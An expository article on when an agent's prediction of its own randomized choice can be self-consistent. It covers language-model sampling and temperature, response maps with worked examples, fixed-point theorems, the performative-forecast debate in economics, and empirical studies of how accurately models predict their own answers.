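# Self-referential fixed points when an agent predicts its own randomized choice

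## What it means for an agent to predict its own randomized choice

An agent predicts its own randomized choice by estimating the probability that it will pick each option. If the agent knows this estimate when it chooses, the estimate can change those probabilities. An estimate that matches the resulting probabilities is a fixed point, which in mathematics is a value that a function maps to itself.

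Public forecasts have the same difficulty. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In self-prediction, the agent that makes the forecast is also the one that reacts to it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, make the problem concrete because they normally pick their words by chance and anyone can ask them about their own choices.

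### How a language model chooses at random

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the context, which is all the text it has at that moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever it has already written. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the complete context as the mathematical input to a model whose parameters, the numbers set in training, stay fixed. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step then picks one. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes this step as a function that takes the probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. For example, if "A" has probability 0.7 and "B" has 0.3, the function can return "A" whenever the random number is below 0.7. The new token is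 added to the context, the model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The context determines the probabilities at each step, and chance enters only through the random numbers, so a model's prediction of its own probabilities can be right or wrong.

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. As Foster (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Mix?*, values below one concentrate probability on the most likely tokens and values above one spread it out. A temperature of zero always selects the most likely token. For any other temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), which is then divided by the total so that the results sum to one. If a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2 at a temperature of one, the probability of A rises to about 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at a temperature of 2.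 A prediction of what a model will choose is therefore about both the model and its settings, and the model may have no way of knowing those settings. Its users may not know them either. Foster could set the temperature of commercial models only where the provider's interface accepted one, and the providers did not disclose all their other sampling settings.

An option often takes more than one token, and its probability is then the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 2026). A model that gives "Option" probability 0.9 and then "A" probability 0.6 answers "Option A" with probability 0.54. The probabilities of the listed options can add up to less than one because the model may produce other text, such as a refusal.

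The probability that a model chooses A is harder to calculate when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because many different trains of reasoning can end in A. The probability is then a sum over every response that ends in A. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines a model's outcome distribution this way. Researchers usually can't compute that sum, so they run the model many times and count how often it chooses A. Precise estimates take many runs. By Foster's figures, 120 replies locate a probability near one half to within about nine percentage points, and 480 replies to within about 4.5.

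These probabilities, whether computed or counted, make up the model's output distribution. They can differ from a probability that the model writes down. "70%" is made of ordinary tokens, and nothing in the mechanism forces the model to choose A seven times in ten after writing it. Arabi and colleagues described to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one draw. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678.

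### Mixed strategies

In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each option and chooses among them at random, while a pure strategy always picks the same option. A standard example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If a player shows one side more often than the other, the opponent can win more than half the time, so in equilibrium each player shows heads half the time. Tax authorities randomize audits and shops randomize the timing of sales for much the same reason.

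Foster separates selecting a mixed strategy from carrying it out, both of which a player of such games must do. This distinction also matters for self-prediction, because a model that reports a 0.4 chance of choosing A may be describing an existing tendency or stating a plan it has yet to carry out. Both count as self-predictions here, and the accuracy of either depends on how often the model chooses A after making the report.

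### The report and the choice

Let c be a context that describes a choice between A and B, and let q be a question such as "How likely are you to choose A?" The model draws a report r from its distribution given c and q. It then makes a choice, a, whose distribution depends on the text in the model's context when it chooses.

In separate-context self-prediction, the model chooses in another conversation that contains c but neither the question nor the report. The report is accurate if it equals P(A | c), the probability of A given c alone, which does not depend on what the model reported. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* describes experiments of this form. A model predicts a property of its behavior on a hypothetical prompt, and the researchers compare the prediction with what the model does on that prompt.

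In same-context self-prediction, the model makes its choice after its report, in the same conversation. It draws a from its distribution given c, q and r, and the report is accurate if P(A | c, q, r) = r. Because r is on both sides of the equation, changing the report to make it more accurate may also change the probability it has to match.

The response map collects all these cases in a single function. For each probability p that the model might report, let

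f(p) = P(a = A | c, q, r = p),

the probability of A once p is in the context as the report. A fixed point, or consistent self-prediction, is a p with f(p) = p. With more than two options, p becomes a list of probabilities that sum to one, f returns another such list, and the definition is otherwise the same. The map belongs to one context, one question and one group of settings, so rewording the question may give a different f.

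Each value of f is an ordinary probability, and an experimenter can estimate it by writing the report into the context and running the choice many times. However, a model may treat a planted report differently from one it produced itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied post-trained models, which developers have trained further after the initial training on text. The entropy of these models' output distributions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. Same-context self-prediction depends on the values of f for reports that the model itself draws. The experimenter can estimate these by sorting natural runs by report, but will have very little data for reports the model rarely gives.

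### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and its response map is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If the reported probability of A rises by ten percentage points, the actual probability rises by five.

| Reported probability of A | Probability of A after the report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 |

Suppose also that the model picks A with probability 0.6 when nobody asks it anything. Then 0.6 is exactly right as a separate-context prediction. But if the model reports 0.6 in the same context, the probability of A becomes 0.5, so the report is wrong. Reporting 0.5 instead is also wrong, because f(0.5) = 0.45. To find a report that is still accurate once the model gives it, solve p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. No other report is accurate, and the error of any report is half its distance from 0.4.

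A graph of the response map has the reported probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The map is a straight line that rises from 0.2 on the left to 0.7 on the right. It crosses the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, once, at 0.4. Reports below 0.4 are too low, because the line lies above the diagonal there, and reports above 0.4 are too high, because the line lies below it. If the report had no influence, the line would be horizontal and the fixed point would be its height. Even that height need not equal P(A | c), since asking the question can shift the choice before the agent answers.

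A curved map can meet the diagonal more than once. In the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues take the probability of a run, after a forecast of p, to be p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate once the newspaper has printed it. A forecast of 0.5 is inaccurate because it leads to a probability of 0.476. Depositors would presumably much prefer the paper to print 0.1, but accuracy alone gives the forecaster no reason to favor it. Whether a map has any fixed point depends largely on whether it is continuous.

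Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honest forecasting because a reader can conclude nothing useful from p if the gap between p and f(p) can be large.

A language model's report is itself a random draw, so the same model may give different reports on different runs. Suppose the model in the worked example reports 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The probability of A is then 0.3 after a report of 0.2 and 0.5 after a report of 0.6. Every report is wrong, but the average report is 0.4 and A comes up 40 percent of the time overall. A test of consistency therefore has to compare each reported value separately with how often A follows it.

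### Why anyone wants such predictions

One use of self-prediction is to learn what a model will do without running it many times. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioral tests cover only a small part of the situations a model will meet in use. Long tasks with tools or several parties also take a lot of resources to stage, and an accurate self-report would take far fewer.

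Models are currently poor at reporting how often they would behave in a given way. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would show behaviors such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, then compared the replies with measured rates on nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they had the exact test items. When the same models were given the same items but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28.

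Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a certain programming problem would be to call any of a list of built-in functions. It estimated a probability of 0.92, but only one of five sampled programs did so. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but if that rate were 0.92, a count this low would occur about twice in ten thousand tries. Models also seem to have trouble predicting their choices between equally good options. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Laine and colleagues, who asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would follow and found their predictions only marginally better than chance.

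Other results are more encouraging. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had models reason through ethical dilemmas ten times each to estimate the probabilities of two actions, then asked them to predict those probabilities without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its snap decisions were, and across the tasks, models on average predicted their own behavior better than other models did. Naphade and colleagues had picked tasks on which models differ widely, which gives self-knowledge more room to improve predictions. That can't fully explain the better results, since Blandfort and Pawar found weak self-prediction even on evaluations where models differ sharply. In all these experiments, the model chose without the prediction in its context, so they measure separate-context accuracy and don't test the response map.

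The other use is planning. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending it the same message, and describes its decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". A model that gives one of two answers with probability 0.3 will give it to about 300 of them. Sometimes this spread is useful. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation program that runs on many phones, out of contact with its developers for a day, while the developers want to learn which content works. If every copy follows the same pure strategy, all users see the same thing and the developers learn very little. They learn more if each copy chooses at random. Tewolde and colleagues treat the copies as a single agent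 that cannot recall what it has done elsewhere. An agent that acts alone and forgets nothing never strictly needs to randomize.

The gain from randomizing can be large. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent faces the same decision up to three times and can't tell whether it has faced it before. Suppose the agent is a driver passing identical exits. Leaving at the third exit pays 10, driving past all three pays 1, and leaving earlier pays nothing. Always leaving earns 0 and always driving on earns 1. A driver who continues with probability x at every exit has an expected payoff of x³ + 10x²(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of about 1.83 at x = 20/27, or about 0.74.

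To judge whether to follow that plan at the current exit, the driver needs to know what they do at the other exits. If the probability of continuing there is above zero but below 20/27, the driver does better by continuing here, and if it is higher, by leaving. A driver who works out that probability on the road is making a same-context self-prediction, and the choice at this exit depends on the result.

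## How asking about a choice changes its probabilities

When someone asks a language model how likely it is to choose A, the question and the model's reply join the text that the model reads before it chooses. The argument that this can change the choice has four steps:

1. A model's output distribution depends on its context.
2. A question put to the model is part of its context.
3. The distribution after the question may therefore differ from the distribution before it.
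4. If the model's report stays in the context, the report may change the distribution again.

The probability of A starts at P(A | c), becomes P(A | c, q) when the question is added, and ends at f(r) after a report of r. In the earlier example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and the model picks A with probability 0.6 when nobody asks it anything. Suppose the question alone, with the model's reply blanked out, lowers this to 0.55. A report of 0.6 then lowers it to 0.5, so the question and the report each take off five percentage points. A report of 0.8 would instead bring the probability back to 0.6. Someone who compared only the start and the end would then see no change, although the question had lowered the probability by five points and the report had raised it by five.

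### Why the shift is possible but not necessary

The model computes its probabilities from the context, so changing the context can change them, but it doesn't have to. For example, a model asked to choose between a correct and an absurd answer may pick the correct one almost every time, whatever else is in the conversation.

The probability of a nearly certain choice is hard to change. Researchers often measure shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because evidence or pressure in the context tends to add to this quantity. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but it raises 0.99 only to 0.996. At a temperature of zero, the choice changes only if the shift makes another option the most likely.

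A question about a choice is part of the model's context only if someone asks it in the conversation where the model chooses. An experimenter may be able to learn the probabilities without asking. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, took a model's confidence from the numbers it computed for each possible answer. This left no trace in the context, whereas a person who has stated their confidence will remember doing so.

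Where the context does change, the effect can be large even if the new text gives no reason to answer differently. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models play a game in which they could answer a question themselves or leave it to a teammate. When they answered, their answer differed from the one they had given outside the game nearly 30 percent of the time. Ackerman mostly used a temperature of zero or recorded the model's most likely answer, so random sampling explains little of this difference. The wording around the question probably caused most of it.

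### What an earlier answer does to the next one

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how an earlier answer in a model's own text affects its next answer, using 22 open-weight models. Each conversation had two yes/no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted Yes as the first answer in one version and No in the other, and kept everything else the same. Changing that one token moved the probability of Yes on the next question by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the models. In the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, it moved by 0.71.

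The direction of the shift is hard to guess in advance. In 15 of the 22 models, a first Yes lowered the chance of a second Yes more often than it raised it. This can be reasonable, because someone who calls chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But the direction also depended on instructions unrelated to the subject of the questions. One model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, became more likely to say Yes after a first Yes on 12 percent of question pairs when told to answer as a survey respondent, and on 81 percent when told to be a helpful assistant. A response map measured under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to the same model under another.

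Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to pick a city's latitude from two options and then give a final answer. Before the final answer, the model saw either its first choice or "xx" in its place, and in most versions it also received advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5 percent of the time when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when it could see its first choice and received no advice.

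In a further experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes presented the wrong answer as the model's own. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time but its real answers only 8.8 percent of the time, so simple copying doesn't explain the earlier result. An earlier answer seems to have the most influence when the model is unsure which answer is correct, which is also when a prediction of its choice is most useful.

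A planted answer can have a different effect when it conflicts with what the model was about to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models largely settle the topic of an open-ended reply before they write its first token. When the researchers started the reply on another topic, the model's next words became less predictable.

These experiments all concern answers such as "Yes", which commit a model to much more than a report of 60 percent does. They make it likely that reporting a probability can change the choice, but they can't show by how much. Measuring that would require separate experiments in which models state probabilities.

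### Predictions about a fresh conversation

A prediction has to be a fixed point to be accurate only if it is made in the same context as the choice. A prediction made in a separate context can't influence the choice, so it is right or wrong in the same way as a weather forecast.

Such reports can still be badly wrong, partly because the model makes them in a separate context. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asked four chatbots for their favorite animal ten times each, always in a new chat. ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 named the octopus every time, while Gemini 3 named the octopus seven times and the dolphin three times.

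Schwitzgebel then began three new chats with each model by asking for its second-favorite animal. The models again named the octopus, in 11 of 12 chats. Having already used the octopus as their second favorite, they mostly picked something else when he then asked for their favorite. They chose crows, ravens or the crow family in eight chats and the octopus in only two.

In ten of these chats, the model had named the octopus as its second favorite animal and another animal as its favorite. Schwitzgebel asked these models whether they would have chosen the octopus if the first question had been about their favorite. Every model said no or probably not. He also asked each model what percentage of the time it would name the octopus as its favorite.

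| Model | Octopus as favorite in fresh chats | Its own estimate, after naming another favorite |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 0% or near it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 2% to 25% |
| Grok 4 | 10 of 10 | 0% or near it |
| Gemini 3 | 7 of 10 | 0% and 30% |

Ten chats per model is a small sample, but the errors are too large to be due to chance. If Claude's true rate had been 25 percent, the highest of its estimates, the probability of it naming the octopus ten times in a row would have been about one in a million. ChatGPT and Grok made the same mistake about ice cream. They tended to name mint chocolate chip as their favorite or second favorite, depending on which question came first.

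However, the fresh-chat rate may not hold for other users. Schwitzgebel mentions a larger test by Sean Harrington in which 22 models chose the octopus only 37 percent of the time. He suggests the difference may come from the choice of models, the exact prompt, later updates or information the chatbots had about him. This makes the true rate less certain, but an estimate of zero would still be wrong.

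Grok defended its estimate of zero by saying, "Crow is my genuine, consistent #1." The only evidence for this in the conversation was that it had just said so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* does not count a model's description of its internal state as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its earlier output. Grok's inference was also wrong, because the earlier output came from an unusual context. Models make similar mistakes about changes to a prompt. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro told Zeng and colleagues that an added misleading statement would not change their answer to a math problem, but it did in at least nine runs out of ten.

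### Whom "you" refers to

The question "What percent of the time would you answer octopus?" could refer to the present chat or to new chats. Zero is probably close to the truth for the present chat, in which the model has just named the crow, but it is badly wrong for new chats. This ambiguity may explain some of the error in the percentages. The models also gave wrong answers about what they would have said if asked for their favorite first, though that question doesn't have the same ambiguity because it describes the alternative conversation.

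A deeper objection is that the "you" in this chat may not be the "you" that would have answered in another. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that the thing a user talks to is perhaps best seen as the thread, or single conversation. On this view, asking for a second-favorite animal might create an interlocutor that really does rank crows above octopuses and would be correct to say so.

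Schwitzgebel replies that the models' answers are still inaccurate. If the interlocutor existed before the first question, it would have named the octopus when asked for its favorite, so its denial is false. If it came into existence only with that question, the accurate answer would have been that it would not have existed and that another interlocutor, one that prefers octopuses, would have answered instead, but no model said anything like this.

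His reply seems right, and we can avoid the issue when predicting behavior. We can ask how often this model will name the octopus when a new conversation begins with "What is your favorite animal?" That rate is the same whether we count the conversations as one speaker or many. The question does have to specify the model, the context and the settings, which "you" leaves open.

### Self-predictions in hidden reasoning

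Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is in the model's context when it chooses, even if the user sees only the final answer, so a model can make a same-context self-prediction that nobody asked for. Suppose a user asks in one chat how likely the model is to choose A in a new one. The new chat contains neither the user's question nor the model's report, as in separate-context self-prediction. But if the model's reasoning there includes "I would probably pick A about 60 percent of the time" before it chooses, the self-prediction is same-context.

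The two predictions are then accurate under different conditions. Suppose the hidden reasoning always contains a prediction of 0.6, and the choice depends on it through the same map as before, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The model then chooses A with probability f(0.6) = 0.5, so a report of 0.5 in the user's chat is accurate, but the 0.6 in the hidden reasoning is wrong. If the model uses the same reasoning to make its report, it is likely to give 0.6 in both places and be wrong in both. The same number can be accurate in both places only if it is the fixed point, 0.4.

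When the hidden prediction varies between runs, the probability in the new chat is an average:

P(A | c) = Σ P(s | c) f(s),

where s is the prediction that appears in the reasoning and the sum covers every value it can take. Runs whose reasoning contains no prediction add a term of their own. The average is still a fixed number that the user's question can't affect. It exists even if every hidden prediction is wrong.

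The effect of a hidden prediction may depend on when the model writes it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model favored as its reasoning progressed. The favored action changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. Even when the model gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, there was a 9 percent chance of at least one more change. A prediction written near the start could therefore influence the outcome. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's distribution over its own final answers stabilizes before the answer appears in the text. A prediction written after that point would be closer to a description of a decision the model had already made. Neither experiment inserted self-predictions into the reasoning, so their effect at each stage is unknown.

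### Introspect-Bench

The ethical-dilemma experiment of Naphade and colleagues belongs to a set of tests called Introspect-Bench, and it shows how much depends on what a prompt asks for. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas with two possible actions and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They gave each dilemma to a model with three different prompts:

- The direct prompt asks for the probabilities of taking action A and action B, and for nothing else.
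- The predictive prompt tells the model that it is about to solve the dilemma step by step. It must not solve it yet, but must predict the probabilities that its "future self" will give after reasoning.
- The step-by-step prompt tells the model to reason through the dilemma in detail and then give its final probabilities.

Call the resulting distributions p* for the direct prompt, p′ for the predictive prompt and p for the step-by-step prompt, each averaged over repeated runs. Naphade and colleagues compared them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another:

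KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where x runs over the two actions. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as q gives too little probability to what p makes likely. For example, suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.6 has a divergence of about 0.09, and a direct answer of 0.3 has a divergence of about 0.53.

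If a model can predict the effect of its own reasoning, KL(p ‖ p′) should be smaller than KL(p ‖ p*). For GPT-5.2, it was much smaller on average. Without the direct prompt as a comparison, a good prediction could simply mean that reasoning had not changed the model's choice probabilities.

There are two reasons for caution. First, all three distributions consist of probabilities that the model wrote down, not counts from repeated choices. A good score therefore means that the model anticipated the probabilities it would later state, which may differ from how often it would take each action. Second, the predictive prompt may simply lead the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that it spread its attention over more of the text under this prompt. They suggest that this produces a broader analysis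 of the dilemma, like the one that reasoning would produce. If so, the model may come closer to its reasoned answer by doing some of the same analysis, with little or no knowledge of its own tendencies.

The predictive prompt also describes a different situation from the one the experiment measured. The phrase "about to be asked" suggests that the model's prediction will still be in context when it solves the dilemma, but the step-by-step answers came from separate runs. A model that took the prompt literally and allowed for the influence of its own prediction could therefore have predicted less accurately.

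Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in fifty.

Blandfort and Pawar found that models had almost no such advantage in predicting their own behavior. A model's behavior had a correlation of 0.24 with its own predictions and 0.35 with the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel, but the one-to-one comparison also showed very little advantage. A model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behavior across many situations, whereas Introspect-Bench mostly concerns the response to a single prompt, so a model may well have some advantage in the narrower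 task and lack it in the broader one. Training models on their own behavior can improve narrow predictions, though it also changes the behavior.

### The Second Chance Game

A model can also show that it anticipates its answers without stating a prediction. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman recorded a model's answers to a set of questions. He then showed it each question again in a new context, without its earlier answer, and told it, "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." To succeed, the model must work out what it would have said and choose a different answer.

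A changed answer is not enough to show this, because a new prompt can change answers by itself. Ackerman therefore ran a control in which the model instead read, "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The control gives the model no reason to avoid its earlier answer, so its rate of change measures the effect of the altered wording. If answers change at a rate g in the game and n in the control, the score is

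(g − n)/(1 − n).

Suppose a model changes 50 percent of its answers in the game and 20 percent in the control. Its score is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.375. If we counted only the changes in the game, its score would be 0.5. A model that always changed its answer in the game would score 1.

Many models scored above zero, and larger and more recent ones tended to do better, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. A score above zero could also have other causes. A model told that it was wrong might pick at random, choose something implausible or become more erratic. Ackerman checked for these using the multiple-choice questions:

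- On questions that a model had first answered wrongly, random picking would produce only chance accuracy. Nearly all the models did better than that.
- A model that picked implausible options would rarely choose its original runner-up. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that four models picked the runner-up in 44 to 73 percent of their changed answers, where chance would give about 33 percent.
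- A model that became more erratic would spread its probabilities more widely than before. Several did, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3, so added randomness may explain their scores.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions. This is fairly good evidence that they used information about their own likely answers, though they may not have predicted those answers explicitly. A model could get the same results by lowering the probability of its most likely option and choosing the next most likely. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, whereas an agent that could predict its own answers would find the confident ones easiest to avoid.

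Schwitzgebel's animal test has no equivalent of the "lost in transmission" prompt. One could ask for a favorite animal after an unrelated question, such as one about a favorite color, and see how often the octopus still came first. Without that comparison, his results show that the earlier exchange changed the answer, but not how much of the change came from naming the octopus second rather than from having any earlier exchange.

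The Second Chance Game tests separate-context self-prediction, because the answer to avoid comes from an earlier conversation and the model can no longer change it. A model that predicts itself perfectly could therefore succeed every time, but even that model could not follow an instruction to give a different answer from the one it is about to give.

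## When a consistent self-prediction exists, and which one is reached

An agent that always does the opposite of what it predicts can never name its own choice correctly, but it may still give an accurate probability. Suppose its response map is f(p) = 1 − p. If it reports a 0.9 chance of A, it picks A only 10 percent of the time, but if it reports 0.5, it picks A half the time and the report is accurate. Whether an agent has an accurate report depends mostly on how its choice responds to small changes in what it reports.

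### Two options

With two options, a fixed point exists whenever the response map f is continuous, which means roughly that its graph has no jumps. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which a report of p is too low. Since f(0) and f(1) are probabilities, g(0) = f(0) is at least zero and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most zero. If either value is zero, the corresponding endpoint is a fixed point. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0, and therefore f(p) = p, for some p between 0 and 1.

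Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a version of this argument that they credit to the economist Herbert Simon. In a square with its rising diagonal drawn, f(0) can be any point on the left side and f(1) any point on the right side. Any unbroken curve that joins the two points and stays within the square must touch the diagonal.

The proof also suggests a way to find a fixed point. In the earlier example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the value f(0.5) = 0.45 is below 0.5, so a fixed point must lie between 0 and 0.5. The value f(0.25) = 0.325 is above 0.25, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten such steps leave a range less than 0.001 wide. With a language model, each step requires many runs, and the later steps require the most because f(p) and p are then nearly equal. By Foster's figures, 480 replies are too few to tell which is larger when they differ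 by less than about 4.5 percentage points.

### Three or more options

For more options, the corresponding result is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem of 1911, which states that every continuous function from a nonempty, compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. A compact set in such a space is bounded and includes its own boundary, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. *An essay on the history of DSGE models* (2024) describes how economists use such theorems to prove that an equilibrium exists in models they can't solve explicitly.

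The possible reports about n options form a set of this kind. For three options the set is a triangle, and each corner represents certainty of choosing one of the options. An agent with finitely many options therefore has a consistent self-prediction if its response map is continuous.

Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors reports how likely it is to show each shape, then plays whatever beats a shape drawn at random from that report. If it reports 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, it plays paper with probability 0.5, scissors with probability 0.3 and rock with probability 0.2. This report is wrong about all three shapes, as is almost every other report. But the actual probabilities vary continuously with the report, so a consistent report must exist, and it is one third for each shape.

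Excluding a boundary value from the permitted reports can also leave the agent without a consistent self-prediction. Suppose f(p) = p/2, and the agent may report any probability except zero. The only fixed point of f is zero, so no permitted report is accurate, although very small ones are nearly accurate.

### An agent with no accurate report

Continuity fails when an agent follows a sharp rule. Consider an agent that picks A exactly when its reported probability of A is below 1/2. Its response map is

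f(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

Once the agent has reported, it is always certain of its choice, so only a report of 0 or 1 could be accurate. But each of these reports leads to the opposite choice. On a graph, the map jumps across the diagonal at 1/2 without touching it. The least inaccurate report is 1/2, which is wrong by 0.5.

People who act on forecasts often use cutoffs of this kind. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at a cutoff in the score used to predict it. The paper also gives an example of a discontinuous response with no fixed point and therefore no stable prediction.

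If we know only that a report can influence the choice, we can't rule out a map like this one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves a general result about causal graphs, which show which variables can influence which others. Without further assumptions, a correct forecast exists in every model that fits the graph only if the forecast doesn't affect its target in any of them. So to show that a same-context self-prediction can be accurate, we need to know more about the agent, for example that its response map is continuous.

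Another way to restore a fixed point is to let the agent randomize at the cutoff. Kakutani's theorem of 1941 covers rules that assign to each report p a set φ(p) of permitted probabilities, instead of the single probability f(p). If every φ(p) is nonempty and convex, and the graph of φ includes its own boundary, then some p belongs to its own set φ(p). For the threshold agent, φ(p) contains only 1 when p is below 1/2 and only 0 when p is above it. If φ(1/2) contains every probability from 0 to 1, the agent can report 1/2, toss a fair coin and be right. If the agent could pick either option after reporting 1/2 but could not randomize between them, φ(1/2) would contain only 0 and 1, and no report would be accurate.

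An agent that is indifferent between its options can choose between them with any probability, including the one it predicted. The driver who passes identical exits is indifferent when the probability of continuing at the other exits is exactly 20/27. Continuing here with the same probability is then as good as any other choice, and it makes the prediction accurate. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a matching report and choice exist, but indifference gives the driver no reason to pick that probability over any other, so something else has to make the driver choose it. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, also depend on randomizing at a threshold.

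Sampling at a positive temperature can turn a sharp rule into a smooth one. Suppose that at a temperature of one, a model's log-odds of choosing A are 4(1/2 − p) after a report of p. A temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, which gives

f(p) = 1/(1 + e^(4(p − 1/2)/T)).

This map is continuous at every temperature above zero, and its fixed point is 1/2. As the temperature falls, the map becomes steeper around 1/2 and approaches the threshold rule. At temperature zero, the model no longer randomizes, and the fixed point disappears.

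### Forecasts that people read

Economists have debated whether self-consistent forecasts can exist. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because a forecast published with authority would change the activity it predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani argued against this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. This distinction is close to the one between separate-context and same-context self-prediction.

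Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts. In a paper of the same year, Simon studied election forecasts, which may lead voters to join the expected winner or rally behind the expected loser. All three treated the outcome as a function R of the published forecast. They used Brouwer's theorem to show that if R is continuous and the outcome is bounded, R has a fixed point, which is a forecast that comes true after people have read it and reacted.

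In their conclusion, Grunberg and Modigliani claim only that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is (quoted in Rochberg, 1967, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*). They call boundedness and continuity sufficient but not necessary. They also say that these conditions are "normally fulfilled" in the world, which several critics have disputed.

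Lobry (2004), in *Mathématiques et autres disciplines*, gives a counterexample with 100 voters. 45 vote for A and 35 for B whatever the forecast. The other 20 vote against the predicted winner, or stay at home if the forecast is a tie.

| Forecast votes for A | Actual votes for A |
|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | 65 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 51 or more | 45 |

No forecast comes true. Lobry concludes that there is no reason to expect R to be continuous. But the example depends on all 20 rebels changing sides at the same point. If instead all of them vote for A when the forecast is 45, and one fewer does so for each additional vote in the forecast, then a forecast of 55 leaves ten rebels voting for A, which brings the total to 55. The rebels still turn away from A as its forecast rises, but an accurate forecast exists because they switch at different forecasts.

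In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* in 1998, the scientist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". This criticism is fair if the forecast is about a single choice or a count of votes. It is weaker if the forecast is about the probability of a choice, because a probability can vary continuously even when there are only two options.

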